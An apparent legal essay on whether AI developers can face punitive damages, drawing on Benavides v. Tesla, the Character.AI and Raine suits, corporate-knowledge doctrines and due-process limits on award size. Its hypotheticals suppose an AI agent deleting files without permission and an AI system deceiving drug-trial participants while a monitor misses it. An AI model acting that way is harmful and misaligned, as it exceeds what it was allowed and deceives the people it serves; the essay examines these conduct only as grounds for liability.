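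Failing to investigate can also look bad to a jury. At the trial described below, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had failed to study how well drivers followed its system's instructions. Tesla (2025) responded in a post-trial motion by listing the studies it had run.

When a company fixes a problem after an accident, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using the fix to prove that the company was culpable or its product defective. But many federal courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the fix, and Ramakrishnan's concern is about investigation.

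A legislature can deal with the problem more directly by requiring companies to investigate and publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer must therefore create that evidence, although its lawyers can still influence how thoroughly it investigates and how it words its findings.

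One advantage of Weil's proposal is that it would weaken a company's incentive to stay ignorant of the risk, because punitive damages would no longer depend on what the company knew. Some incentive would remain, since a recorded estimate of the risk would still help the plaintiff prove N. But a company that ran the test could use the result to reduce the risk, and with it the damages it would owe. Under the present rule, careful researchers and reckless ones both leave written records, and a jury may fail to tell them apart.

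### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest thing to a full trial of these questions arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited its speed to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

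According to the District Court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot disengaged and displayed a visual alert.

McGee admitted that he had not been looking, that he understood it was his job to stop at signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid collisions. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective and its warnings inadequate. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the three missing features they wanted: software to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads (geofencing), a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic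 braking for obstacles outside the lane.

#### The evidence of recklessness

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to throw out the claim for punitive damages before trial. Her reasons match the elements of recklessness fairly closely.

Tesla had received a specific warning. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. Its manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on while driving on a two-lane county road.

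There was also evidence that Tesla could have fixed the problem and that other manufacturers had avoided it. Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had made large public claims for the system. One Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though nobody proved that McGee had seen it. Bloom concluded that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and make more money.

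McGee's car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot if he ignored enough warnings. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, some less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, put the car into park and then back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025).

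In its post-trial motion, Tesla presented the strikeout rule as proof of care. It said that it had introduced the rule in 2016 to keep drivers attentive, that its engineers had considered in advance how drivers might misuse Autopilot, and that it continually reviewed data from customers' cars to improve safety. It argued that the plaintiffs had shown, at most, that experts disagreed about whether it did enough. Both sides had a point about the strikeouts, because Tesla had built a safeguard against this kind of driver, but his 23 recorded strikeouts showed that it wasn't working on him.

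#### The verdict

The trial took place in the summer of 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the plaintiffs relied entirely on strict-liability theories, so the jury could award compensation without finding fault. To award punitive damages, however, it had to find intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains.

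In August the jury put the total harm at $129 million and found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore $42.57 million, with $19.47 million for Benavides's family and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported. *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side by the law firm WSHB, called the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

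A jury can assign Tesla only 33 per cent of the responsibility for the accident and still punish it heavily, because it divides responsibility by comparing the parties but decides on punitive damages by asking how badly one party behaved. A driver looking for his phone can be the main cause of a crash even if the carmaker was reckless. The 33 per cent share does support Tesla's argument about the size of the award, however. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap is $127.71 million, less than the award. If it counts the full $129 million, as the Chamber says Bloom did, the cap is $387 million, well above the award.

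Tesla asked Bloom to overturn or reduce the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Electrek reports that she had separately sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla says in its motion that Bloom told the plaintiffs the missing data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after their lawyers had talked about it throughout the trial.

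#### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026, several outside groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation asks the court to rule out punitive damages in a strict-liability case if the manufacturer complied with industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if somebody else's misuse of the product was the main cause of the injury. The foundation says Tesla meets all three conditions.

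Few manufacturers would pay punitive damages if any one of these conditions were enough. The case law behind the first is also weaker than the brief implies. One of the decisions it cites treats compliance with industry standards as evidence against punitive damages, though not necessarily conclusive evidence. Tesla had asked Bloom to tell the jury that compliance ruled out punitive damages, and she declined.

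The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that safety features that are novel one year seem basic a few years later, so a jury in 2025 might, in hindsight, have blamed Tesla for leaving out features that few cars had in 2019. They add that Tesla could have reduced its risk of liability by offering no driver assistance at all, which would have made its cars more dangerous. The worry about hindsight is fair, but General Motors had been selling a system with both geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017. Tesla has a better argument in the evidence of the plaintiffs' own experts, which indicates that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

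Both groups rely heavily on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, another case about a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. A Florida appeals court ruled in February 2025 that the dead driver's widow could not claim punitive damages because she had not shown that Tesla likely knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The court said that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

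Bloom declined to follow *Banner* because the court there had ruled at the pleading stage, when the plaintiff was still trying to add the claim to her complaint, and apparently had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Washington Legal Foundation objects that the *Banner* plaintiff asked for punitive damages only after both sides had finished gathering evidence. The Chamber adds that a federal court applying Florida law must normally follow Florida's appeals courts unless it has good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree.

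A newer decision, issued by the Florida Supreme Court in June 2026, may help the plaintiffs. The court held that judges may not weigh the evidence when a plaintiff asks to add a claim for punitive damages, and that the clear and convincing standard applies only at trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Co* records the ruling, which rejected the Chamber's position. *Banner* arose from such a request, and its remarks about the state of the art look like a judgment about whose evidence was better. If they are, *Banner* is now a weaker precedent. Tesla can still argue that a jury should not have found the evidence in its own case clear and convincing.

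The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A week later, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers backed them, arguing that punitive damages encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court could restore the jury's number, cut it or remove the punitive award. Removal is a real possibility because Florida courts have rarely allowed punitive damages over defective cars. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation.

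### From a car to a frontier model

The verdict shows that a jury will find a technology company reckless without evidence that anyone there wanted to hurt people, and that a judge will let the finding stand. The important evidence was that Tesla had a written warning from a public body about a particular weakness, that there had already been a fatal crash, and that a remedy existed.

A chatbot or AI agent that keeps failing in one known way could produce a similar record. For example, suppose a company's agent has twice deleted customers' files without permission. Its engineers propose a confirmation step that would take a week to build, but managers refuse because users might find it annoying. If the agent then wipes a hospital's records, the plaintiffs would have a case much like the one against Tesla. Their case would be stronger in one respect, because Tesla could blame McGee, while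 a hospital that left the agent running might not share any of the fault.

The parallel is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be no previous fatality and probably no agreed remedy. Weil says that nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. If that is right, a jury might struggle to identify a cheap precaution that the developer ignored. The plaintiffs would do better to point to ordinary measures, such as restricting the system's access to other computers, releasing it to fewer users first or having a person approve its riskier actions.

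Industry standards would also play a different role for AI developers, which have largely written their own safety policies, whereas carmakers have federal regulators and an engineering society that defines levels of automation. If compliance with industry practice were a complete defence, as Tesla's supporters would like, AI developers could protect themselves from punitive damages by agreeing on minimal precautions. But if a company broke a policy it had written, that could strengthen the case for punitive damages, since the company would find it hard to claim that nobody had thought of the precaution.

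### The chatbot suits

Families have begun asking for punitive damages against AI companies in a few lawsuits over suicides. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with the company's founders and Google, for compensation and punitive damages.

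Part of her case was that the founders had previously worked on chatbots at Google, which had declined to release their system because of safety concerns. If she was right about Google's caution, it would help to show that the founders knew about the danger when they launched their own product.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but did not decide whether anyone had been reckless. In January 2026 the companies and the family told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case will not resolve that question.

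*Raine v. OpenAI* is a California case, so section 3294 applies. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. California does not allow punitive damages on a wrongful death claim, so the parents ask for them on Adam's behalf, as damages he could have claimed had he lived.

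Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release the model before a competitor's. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, claiming that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI answered in November that it had not caused Adam's death, that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. At the end of 2025 the case was still at the pleading stage, and the court had made no finding on either side's account.

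If the claim reaches a jury, the two sides will probably argue about ChatGPT's warnings much as they argued about Tesla's strikeouts. OpenAI can present the warnings as evidence that it cared what happened to its users. The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued anyway. Those flags would be a far more specific warning to the company than the one Tesla received, because they concerned the person who died. But software did the flagging, and quite possibly nobody at OpenAI read any of those messages while he was alive.

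## Whose state of mind counts when the defendant is a company?

A company such as OpenAI or Tesla has no mind of its own. Mihailis Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, quotes a California appeals court's remark that corporations lack "minds capable of recklessness, wickedness, or intent to injure or deceive". When a jury finds that a company acted with malice, it has normally found malice in a person who works there, and the law attributes that person's state of mind to the company. States disagree about whose state of mind can be attributed in this way.

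### The broad rule and the complicity rule

An employer pays compensation for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is vicarious liability, and some states extend it to punitive damages.

Suppose the dog that bit the jogger belongs to a security company, and a handler set it on her because she ran too close to a client's warehouse. The company's directors have never heard of him. Under the broad rule, the company still pays punitive damages for his malice if he was acting within the scope of his employment. Under a standard definition quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), an employee acts within that scope when he does the kind of work he was hired for, at roughly the authorised time and place, and at least partly to serve his employer. An act may fall within the scope even if the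 employer had expressly forbidden it.

California's highest court rejected the broad rule in 1896, because making a master pay for a servant's malice would "punish a man for that of which he is not guilty". States that agree mostly follow the complicity rule in section 909 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which gives the jogger four ways to get punitive damages from the company:

- **Authorisation.** The company or one of its managers authorised both the act and the manner of it, for example by telling handlers to set their dogs on anyone near the fence.
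- **Reckless hiring or retention.** The handler was unfit for the job, and the company or a manager was reckless in employing him or keeping him on. He might have done the same thing twice before.
- **Managerial capacity.** The person who set the dog on her was himself a manager acting within the scope of his job, such as the head of the branch.
- **Ratification.** The company or a manager learned what the handler had done and approved it.

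According to a comment on section 909, it is usually improper to punish an employer who is "personally innocent". But even the complicity rule allows it when the employee at fault was employed in a managerial capacity. A company can then be punished for a branch head's wrongdoing even if it chose him carefully and forbade the conduct. The comment's justification is that the prospect of paying punitive damages will deter companies from putting unfit people in important jobs.

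It is hard to say how many states follow each rule. A federal appeals court said in 1989 that most courts used the broad rule, but South Dakota's highest court said in 1991 that the states were almost evenly divided.

### Who is a managing agent?

Section 3294(b) of California's Civil Code contains a version of the complicity rule. Under the statute, as quoted in the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc* (1999), a company pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an "officer, director, or managing agent" committed, authorised or ratified the wrong, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. The legislature chose "conscious disregard" over the Restatement's "reckless" so that a company would not pay merely for failing to look into a job applicant's past.

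Thomas White, an assistant manager at an Ultramar convenience store, testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing. Later that day Lorraine Salla, who supervised the area's stores, fired him, saying he had taken a soda without paying. A jury awarded White $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. Ultramar argued that Salla was too junior for her motives to count as the company's.

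The court held that the power to hire and fire does not make someone a managing agent, since almost every supervisor has it. A managing agent must exercise "substantial discretionary authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy". Salla qualified because she ran eight stores with at least 65 employees and her superiors left most of the decisions to her. That is a generous reading of "corporate policy". Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result, called her in effect a local supervisor and thought she apparently could not fire White without approval from above. He thought it was enough that she had made policy ad hoc by retaliating against a witness.

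A job title doesn't settle whether someone is a managing agent. The court had said in an earlier case that a company cannot protect itself by giving crucial policy decisions to somebody with a non-managerial title. At an AI company, a head of safety who decides which models are fit for release would probably be a managing agent, and a tester who runs a fixed set of tests probably would not. The leader of a small team who waives a written safety requirement to meet a deadline would be a harder case. Mosk read a decision about a badly repaired tyre as one in which a plant manager had created an "implicit local policy" by ignoring the company's repair standards. The majority cited the same decision as one that refused punitive damages.

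Hiring a contractor does not always protect a company from punitive damages. In 2009 a California appeals court affirmed about $646,000 in punitive damages against an insurer that had hired an outside claims administrator, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Major v. Western Home* (2009). AI developers that pay outside firms to test their models may face the same argument.

### The good-faith defence

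In Kolstad v. American Dental Association, five of the nine Supreme Court justices added a defence to the complicity rule. An employer does not pay punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if the decision was contrary to the employer's own good-faith efforts to obey Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. Carole Kolstad had sued after the association promoted a man to a job she had applied for. A jury found sex discrimination and awarded her $52,718 in back pay, but the trial judge did not let it consider punitive damages.

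The majority worried that the ordinary rule would discourage employers from training their managers. A manager who has taken a course on discrimination law can't easily claim that he didn't know he was breaking it, so under that rule training makes punitive damages against the employer more likely. Ramakrishnan has much the same concern about safety testing.

*Kolstad* does not entitle an AI developer with a published safety policy to this defence in an ordinary tort case. The justices were interpreting a federal statute and changed the common-law rule to suit that statute's purpose, which is mainly to prevent discrimination. State courts can decide whether to adopt the defence. In *White*, the California court said that a specific written policy, applied in good faith, *might* limit a company's liability, but left the question for a later case. Mosk warned against letting a company use a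 "pro forma" policy as protection while letting its junior managers do as they like.

Even where a court accepted the defence, it would help only a company whose manager had defied the policy, not one whose board had adopted a weak policy that everyone followed.

### Adding up what employees know

All of these rules require the plaintiff to find at least one guilty person. A large company may have no such person, because the facts that would have made any one person guilty are scattered among people who never spoke to each other. Some courts have responded with the collective-knowledge doctrine, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees learned in the course of their work.

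The leading authority is a criminal case, the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank and acquitted two head tellers. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead innocence because of it.

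The crime also required wilfulness, which the judge did not let the jury find simply by adding up what different employees knew. The jury had to find either that one employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because McDonough was "a good customer". Diamantis describes the knowledge in this case as split between employees, but according to the court's opinion both head tellers knew about the withdrawals and about the bank's reporting duty. The case is therefore legal authority for adding up employees' knowledge, but a weak example of knowledge that was actually split between them.

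Recklessness likewise requires both knowledge of the facts and indifference to the danger. Adding up employees' knowledge can establish that the company knew the facts but not that it was indifferent, because a person cannot be indifferent to a danger he doesn't know exists. The bank argued on appeal that the doctrine would convict companies merely for bad internal communication, and many scholars have since made the same objection.

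Diamantis makes a more precise objection to the collective knowledge doctrine. He imagines giving someone $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asking whether she now has five dollars. She has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know the answer until she adds up the amounts. Courts that apply the doctrine, he argues, credit a company with every fact its employees know and every conclusion that follows from those facts, which is more than any human could work out.

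It is unclear how widely courts accept the doctrine. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, in the University of Chicago Law Review, most federal appeals courts have adopted it, but Diamantis describes most of them as unfriendly to it.

### Three people and a release

Suppose a developer is about to release the AI system that will run the drug trial. A tester sees the system deceive a simulated patient and records this in her team's database, assuming the monitoring software will catch such behaviour in real use. A security engineer knows the monitoring software misses this kind of deception but has no reason to think the system deceives anyone. An executive approves the release knowing neither fact. The system deceives the real participants, the monitoring software misses it, and the participants fall ill.

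The broad rule doesn't help the participants get punitive damages. The tester thought the monitor would work, the engineer thought it had nothing to catch, and the executive had heard of no problem. One or more of them may have been negligent, but none was reckless, so there is no guilty state of mind to attribute to the company.

A claim under the complicity rule fails for the same reason. The executive is a manager and authorised the release, but approving something that seems safe is not outrageous. The result is the same in California under section 3294(b), and the company does not need the good-faith defence. If she learns both facts a week later and leaves the system running, she may well be reckless from then on, and participants who fall ill after that would have a much better claim.

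Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, the company knew that its model deceived people and that its monitor would miss the deception. Anyone who knew both facts would have seen the danger. The participants still have to prove indifference, which requires evidence about why nobody put the two facts together. If the executive had turned down a request to merge the two teams' databases because she did not want a written record of problems, a jury could call that flagrant organisational indifference. If nobody had thought of merging them, the failure would look like carelessness.

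The result changes when one person knows both facts. In the table, that person sees the danger and does nothing, and a jury finds him or her reckless.

| Rule | A junior engineer hides both facts | The executive knows both and approves |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | Company pays | Company pays |
| Complicity rule | Company pays only if management authorised or ratified this, or was reckless in employing him | Company pays |
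| California's section 3294(b) | As above, but management must have *known* he was unfit | Company pays if she consciously disregarded the danger |
| Complicity rule plus a good-faith defence | As under the complicity rule | Company may escape if she defied a safety policy it applied in good faith |

A start-up whose founder ran both tests herself and released the model anyway would be in the right-hand column. The larger developer escapes punitive damages, although it released the same model with the same broken monitor and had more people who could have noticed the problem. It need not have planned this. Diamantis points out that information naturally becomes scattered in a big organisation, and AI developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict it, such as keeping a security weakness from people who might exploit it. But a rule that reduces a company's legal risk when its testers and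 engineers don't talk is a poor rule for a dangerous technology.

### Proposals for reform

Diamantis wants courts to decide what a company knew by considering effort and obviousness. Effort is how much work it would have taken the company to gather and combine the scattered facts, and obviousness is whether similar companies in similar circumstances do so. The less work it would have taken and the more common the practice, the readier a court should be to treat the company as knowing. He developed the test for criminal law but thinks it would apply to civil cases with modest changes and has implications for recklessness too.

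His own example resembles the one above with three people. A gas pipeline explodes because the office staff knew the safety standards, the field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline, and the two groups had no channel between them. The channel might be missing because of a technical fault that nobody could have foreseen, because executives thought it too expensive, or because an executive had closed it to limit the company's liability. The rule that one employee must know everything acquits the company in all three situations. The usual law on wilful blindness doesn't cover even the executive who closed the channel, because she kept other people ignorant, not herself.

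The company in the AI example could have put the facts together with one shared database or one meeting. If other developers routinely send test results and monitoring failures to the same reviewer, a court using Diamantis's test would probably find that the company knew of the danger.

The difficulty is that courts use the cost of a precaution and the practice of the industry to decide whether somebody was *negligent*. A company that "knows" whatever it could cheaply have worked out is very close to one that should have known, which Maryland's highest court refused to accept as a basis for punitive damages. Diamantis replies that the law already treats some states of mind, such as wilful blindness, as knowledge because they are equally blameworthy. That seems right for the executive who closed the channel, but much less so for a company that never got round to opening one. Comparison with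 similar companies also works badly when only a handful of firms build frontier models, because none will look unusual if all of them keep their testers and security engineers apart.

Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, has a narrower proposal that avoids most of these problems. English criminal law traditionally looked for a company's guilty mind among its most senior people, and a 2023 statute widened the group. Sarch (2024), in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*, argues that managers can still get around the wider test by stopping information from reaching anyone who would then have the full picture. According to a press release on AlphaGalileo, he would add up employees' knowledge only in a restricted class of cases involving this kind of interference. His rule would cover the executive who kept the databases apart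 to avoid a record, but not the developer whose teams simply didn't talk.

Diamantis's earlier *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) makes a bolder proposal, which is to let juries infer what a company wanted or knew from what it did, as people readily do with groups outside court. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law School Associate Mihailis Diamantis on Corporate Criminal Minds* quotes his argument that this would spare courts from examining every employee's state of mind. Jurors in the AI case could infer from the deceptive model, the useless monitor and the release date that the company did not care. But a careless release and a callous one can look the same from outside, particularly to jurors who have just heard from the people who became ill as a result.

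This approach would allow a company to have a state of mind that no human in it had. Existing law very rarely goes that far. Flagrant organisational indifference comes closest, but in *Bank of New England* the finding could also rest on a head teller's state of mind. Some scholars think even the present rules go too far. Diamantis quotes Albert Alschuler's view that blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen, and Alschuler adds that innocent shareholders pay the fine. That is a serious objection to retribution, but it has less force against Weil's proposal, because he wants the expected cost of a catastrophe to fall on the company, and so on the shareholders who profit from taking the risk.

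But none of these reforms would be enough for Weil's proposal. They would change whose knowledge a court attributes to the company, but a developer that took every cheap precaution would still not be reckless.

Diamantis's effort test would matter more in the Raines' case if nobody at OpenAI read the software's flags on their son's messages, because no employee would have known what the flags revealed. The test might treat the company as knowing anyway, since the software had already gathered the information and somebody only had to look. Under section 3294(b), the parents would do better to find out who decided what should happen after a flag. If an officer knew that the system was flagging users at risk of suicide and chose to let those conversations continue, a court could attribute that decision to OpenAI even if the officer had never heard of Adam Raine.

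## Does the US Constitution allow punishment for harm that did not happen?

Suppose the participants in the drug trial overcome these obstacles, either by proving recklessness or because their state no longer requires it, and the jury awards each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. The company would then challenge the awards under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking anyone's property without due process of law. The US Supreme Court applies that clause to the size of a punitive award as well as to the procedure behind it. According to the Congressional Research Service's (2007) summary of the cases, states have broad discretion over punitive damages but may not impose "grossly excessive" ones.

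### A worthless deed and a repainted car

TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance Resources a 22 per cent royalty for drilling rights in West Virginia. According to *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp*, a case summary by the legal-research company StrongSuit, TXO then set out to force the royalty down. It paid $6,000 for another company's supposed claim to the rights, tried to get a former owner to sign a false affidavit, and brought a lawsuit it knew to be frivolous. Alliance's only actual loss was the $19,000 it spent defending itself. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times that loss.

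The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). Three justices compared it with the amount Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked, rather than with the $19,000. They reasoned that this potential loss was at least $1 million, and perhaps several times that, so the ratio was no more than about 10 to 1. They borrowed an example from West Virginia's highest court. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a law firm's page, reproduces the example, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

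That is a near-miss case, and the passage helps Weil more than any other in the Court's opinions. But only three justices signed it. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted to uphold the award mainly because TXO had acted with malice, and Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas did so because they thought the clause set no limit on the amount.

Three years later the Court struck down a punitive award as excessive for the first time. Ira Gore had bought a new BMW in Alabama for about $40,750 and found out nine months later that it had been repainted. BMW's policy was to sell a damaged car as new, without telling the dealer, if the repair cost no more than 3 per cent of the price. Gore put his loss at $4,000. He showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new and asked the jury for $4 million, roughly $4,000 for each car. The jury agreed, but Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million because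 only 14 of the cars had been sold in Alabama.

In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a punitive award already reduced to $2 million was grossly excessive. They gave three guideposts for judging such awards: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with the fines or other penalties a state imposes for similar conduct. BMW had treated its customers badly but endangered nobody. The award was 500 times the plaintiff's loss, and Alabama's fine for comparable conduct was $2,000. The Alabama court later reduced the award to $50,000.

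Gore's calculation was a simpler version of Weil's formula. He added up the harm BMW had done to everyone and claimed the total in one lawsuit. The justices did not yet say whether a plaintiff could do that within a single state. They even wrote in a footnote that the "error-free portion" of the verdict would have been $56,000, or $4,000 for each of the 14 Alabama cars.

### The single-digit ratio

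In 1981 Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane road in Utah. An oncoming driver swerved to avoid him and died in a crash that left another man permanently disabled. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, rejected offers to settle for his $50,000 policy limit. It assured him and his wife that their assets were safe, then lost at trial. The judgment was $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay more than the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put a for-sale sign on their house.

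State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith. A jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensation, which the judge reduced to $1 million, and $145 million in punitive damages, which Utah's highest court upheld. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that a ratio of punitive damages to compensation of 145 to 1 was far too high. It declined to set a fixed limit but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It added that where compensation is substantial, the limit might be 1 to 1. That statement is the natural basis for Tesla's argument in *Benavides* that its punitive damages cannot exceed the compensation.

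The Court said that higher ratios could be constitutional where an especially bad act caused only a small economic loss, or where the injury was hard to detect or to value. On remand, the Utah court awarded the Campbells about $9 million in punitive damages, nine times their compensation and the highest single-digit ratio.

Lower courts have taken the guideposts seriously. In *Bennett v. Reynolds*, a Texas dispute over thirteen stolen cattle worth about $5,300, the jury awarded $1.25 million in punitive damages against a rancher and his company. The law firm Liskow reports that the Texas Supreme Court applied the guideposts, found the award unconstitutional and sent the case back for a reduction.

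Courts sometimes uphold punitive awards above a single-digit ratio. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, also decided in 2003, a brother and sister stayed at a Motel 6 in Chicago that its managers knew to be infested with bedbugs. The motel had refused an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500, and desk clerks had instructions to call the insects ticks. The jury gave each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to 1, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the award. Judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, reasoned that a motel that pays for only some of the harm it does should pay more when it is caught. This is Polinsky and Shavell's argument, and it helped to justify the award.

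But the motel had acted deliberately, and few guests would have sued for only $5,000. An AI company could argue that $100,000 per participant is enough to attract a lawyer, especially when 100 people sue together.

The 1 to 1 ratio in *Exxon* is a rule of maritime common law, so it does not bind state courts in ordinary cases, and Congress could change it. A footnote in the opinion could still hurt the trial participants. In it, the Court suggested that the constitutional limit in that case might also be 1 to 1, because the fishermen had together recovered a substantial amount, about $500 million. The Court considered that total instead of each fisherman's share. A judge could also call the trial participants' total of $10 million substantial.

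### Two hundred to one, or one to one?

Each participant's $20 million award is 200 times their compensation. Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples but notes that some precedents support them. If punitive damages were nine times compensation, each participant would get $900,000 and the company would pay $90 million in total, or 4.5 per cent of the $2 billion of expected harm. If they were equal to compensation, the company would pay $10 million, or 0.5 per cent of the expected harm.

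A court could use *TXO* to lower the ratio without reducing the award. If the $2 billion counts as potential harm, each participant's one-hundredth share is $20 million. The award then roughly equals the harm, and a court could uphold it even under the strictest reading of *State Farm*.

Counting potential harm helps less with the version of the formula that gives companies the right incentive. If a near miss had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, that version awards each participant $200 million, which is ten times their share of the potential harm. If the chance was 1 per cent, the award is 100 times that share. A judge comparing the award with the potential harm has no obvious reason to adjust for how unlikely the near miss was.

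### Strangers to the lawsuit

The bigger problem with the escape comes from another cigarette case. Jesse Williams smoked three packs of Marlboros a day and died of lung cancer. An Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had deceived him into thinking smoking was safe, and awarded his widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over 40 years. Philip Morris asked the judge to tell the jurors not to punish it for injuring those other people, who could bring their own lawsuits. The judge refused.

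The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the company in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), holding that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The majority reasoned that a defendant cannot answer claims by people who are not there. Philip Morris, for example, might have shown that some of the other smokers knew the danger. The jury would also have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they had suffered. The majority also found no authority for punishing a defendant in this way.

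The *Williams* majority wrote that a court may consider potential harm in judging whether an award is reasonable, but only "harm potentially caused *the plaintiff*". The three justices in *TXO* had also mentioned possible harm to other victims if similar behaviour went undeterred, but the *Williams* majority read their opinion as comparing the award with potential harm to the plaintiff alone.

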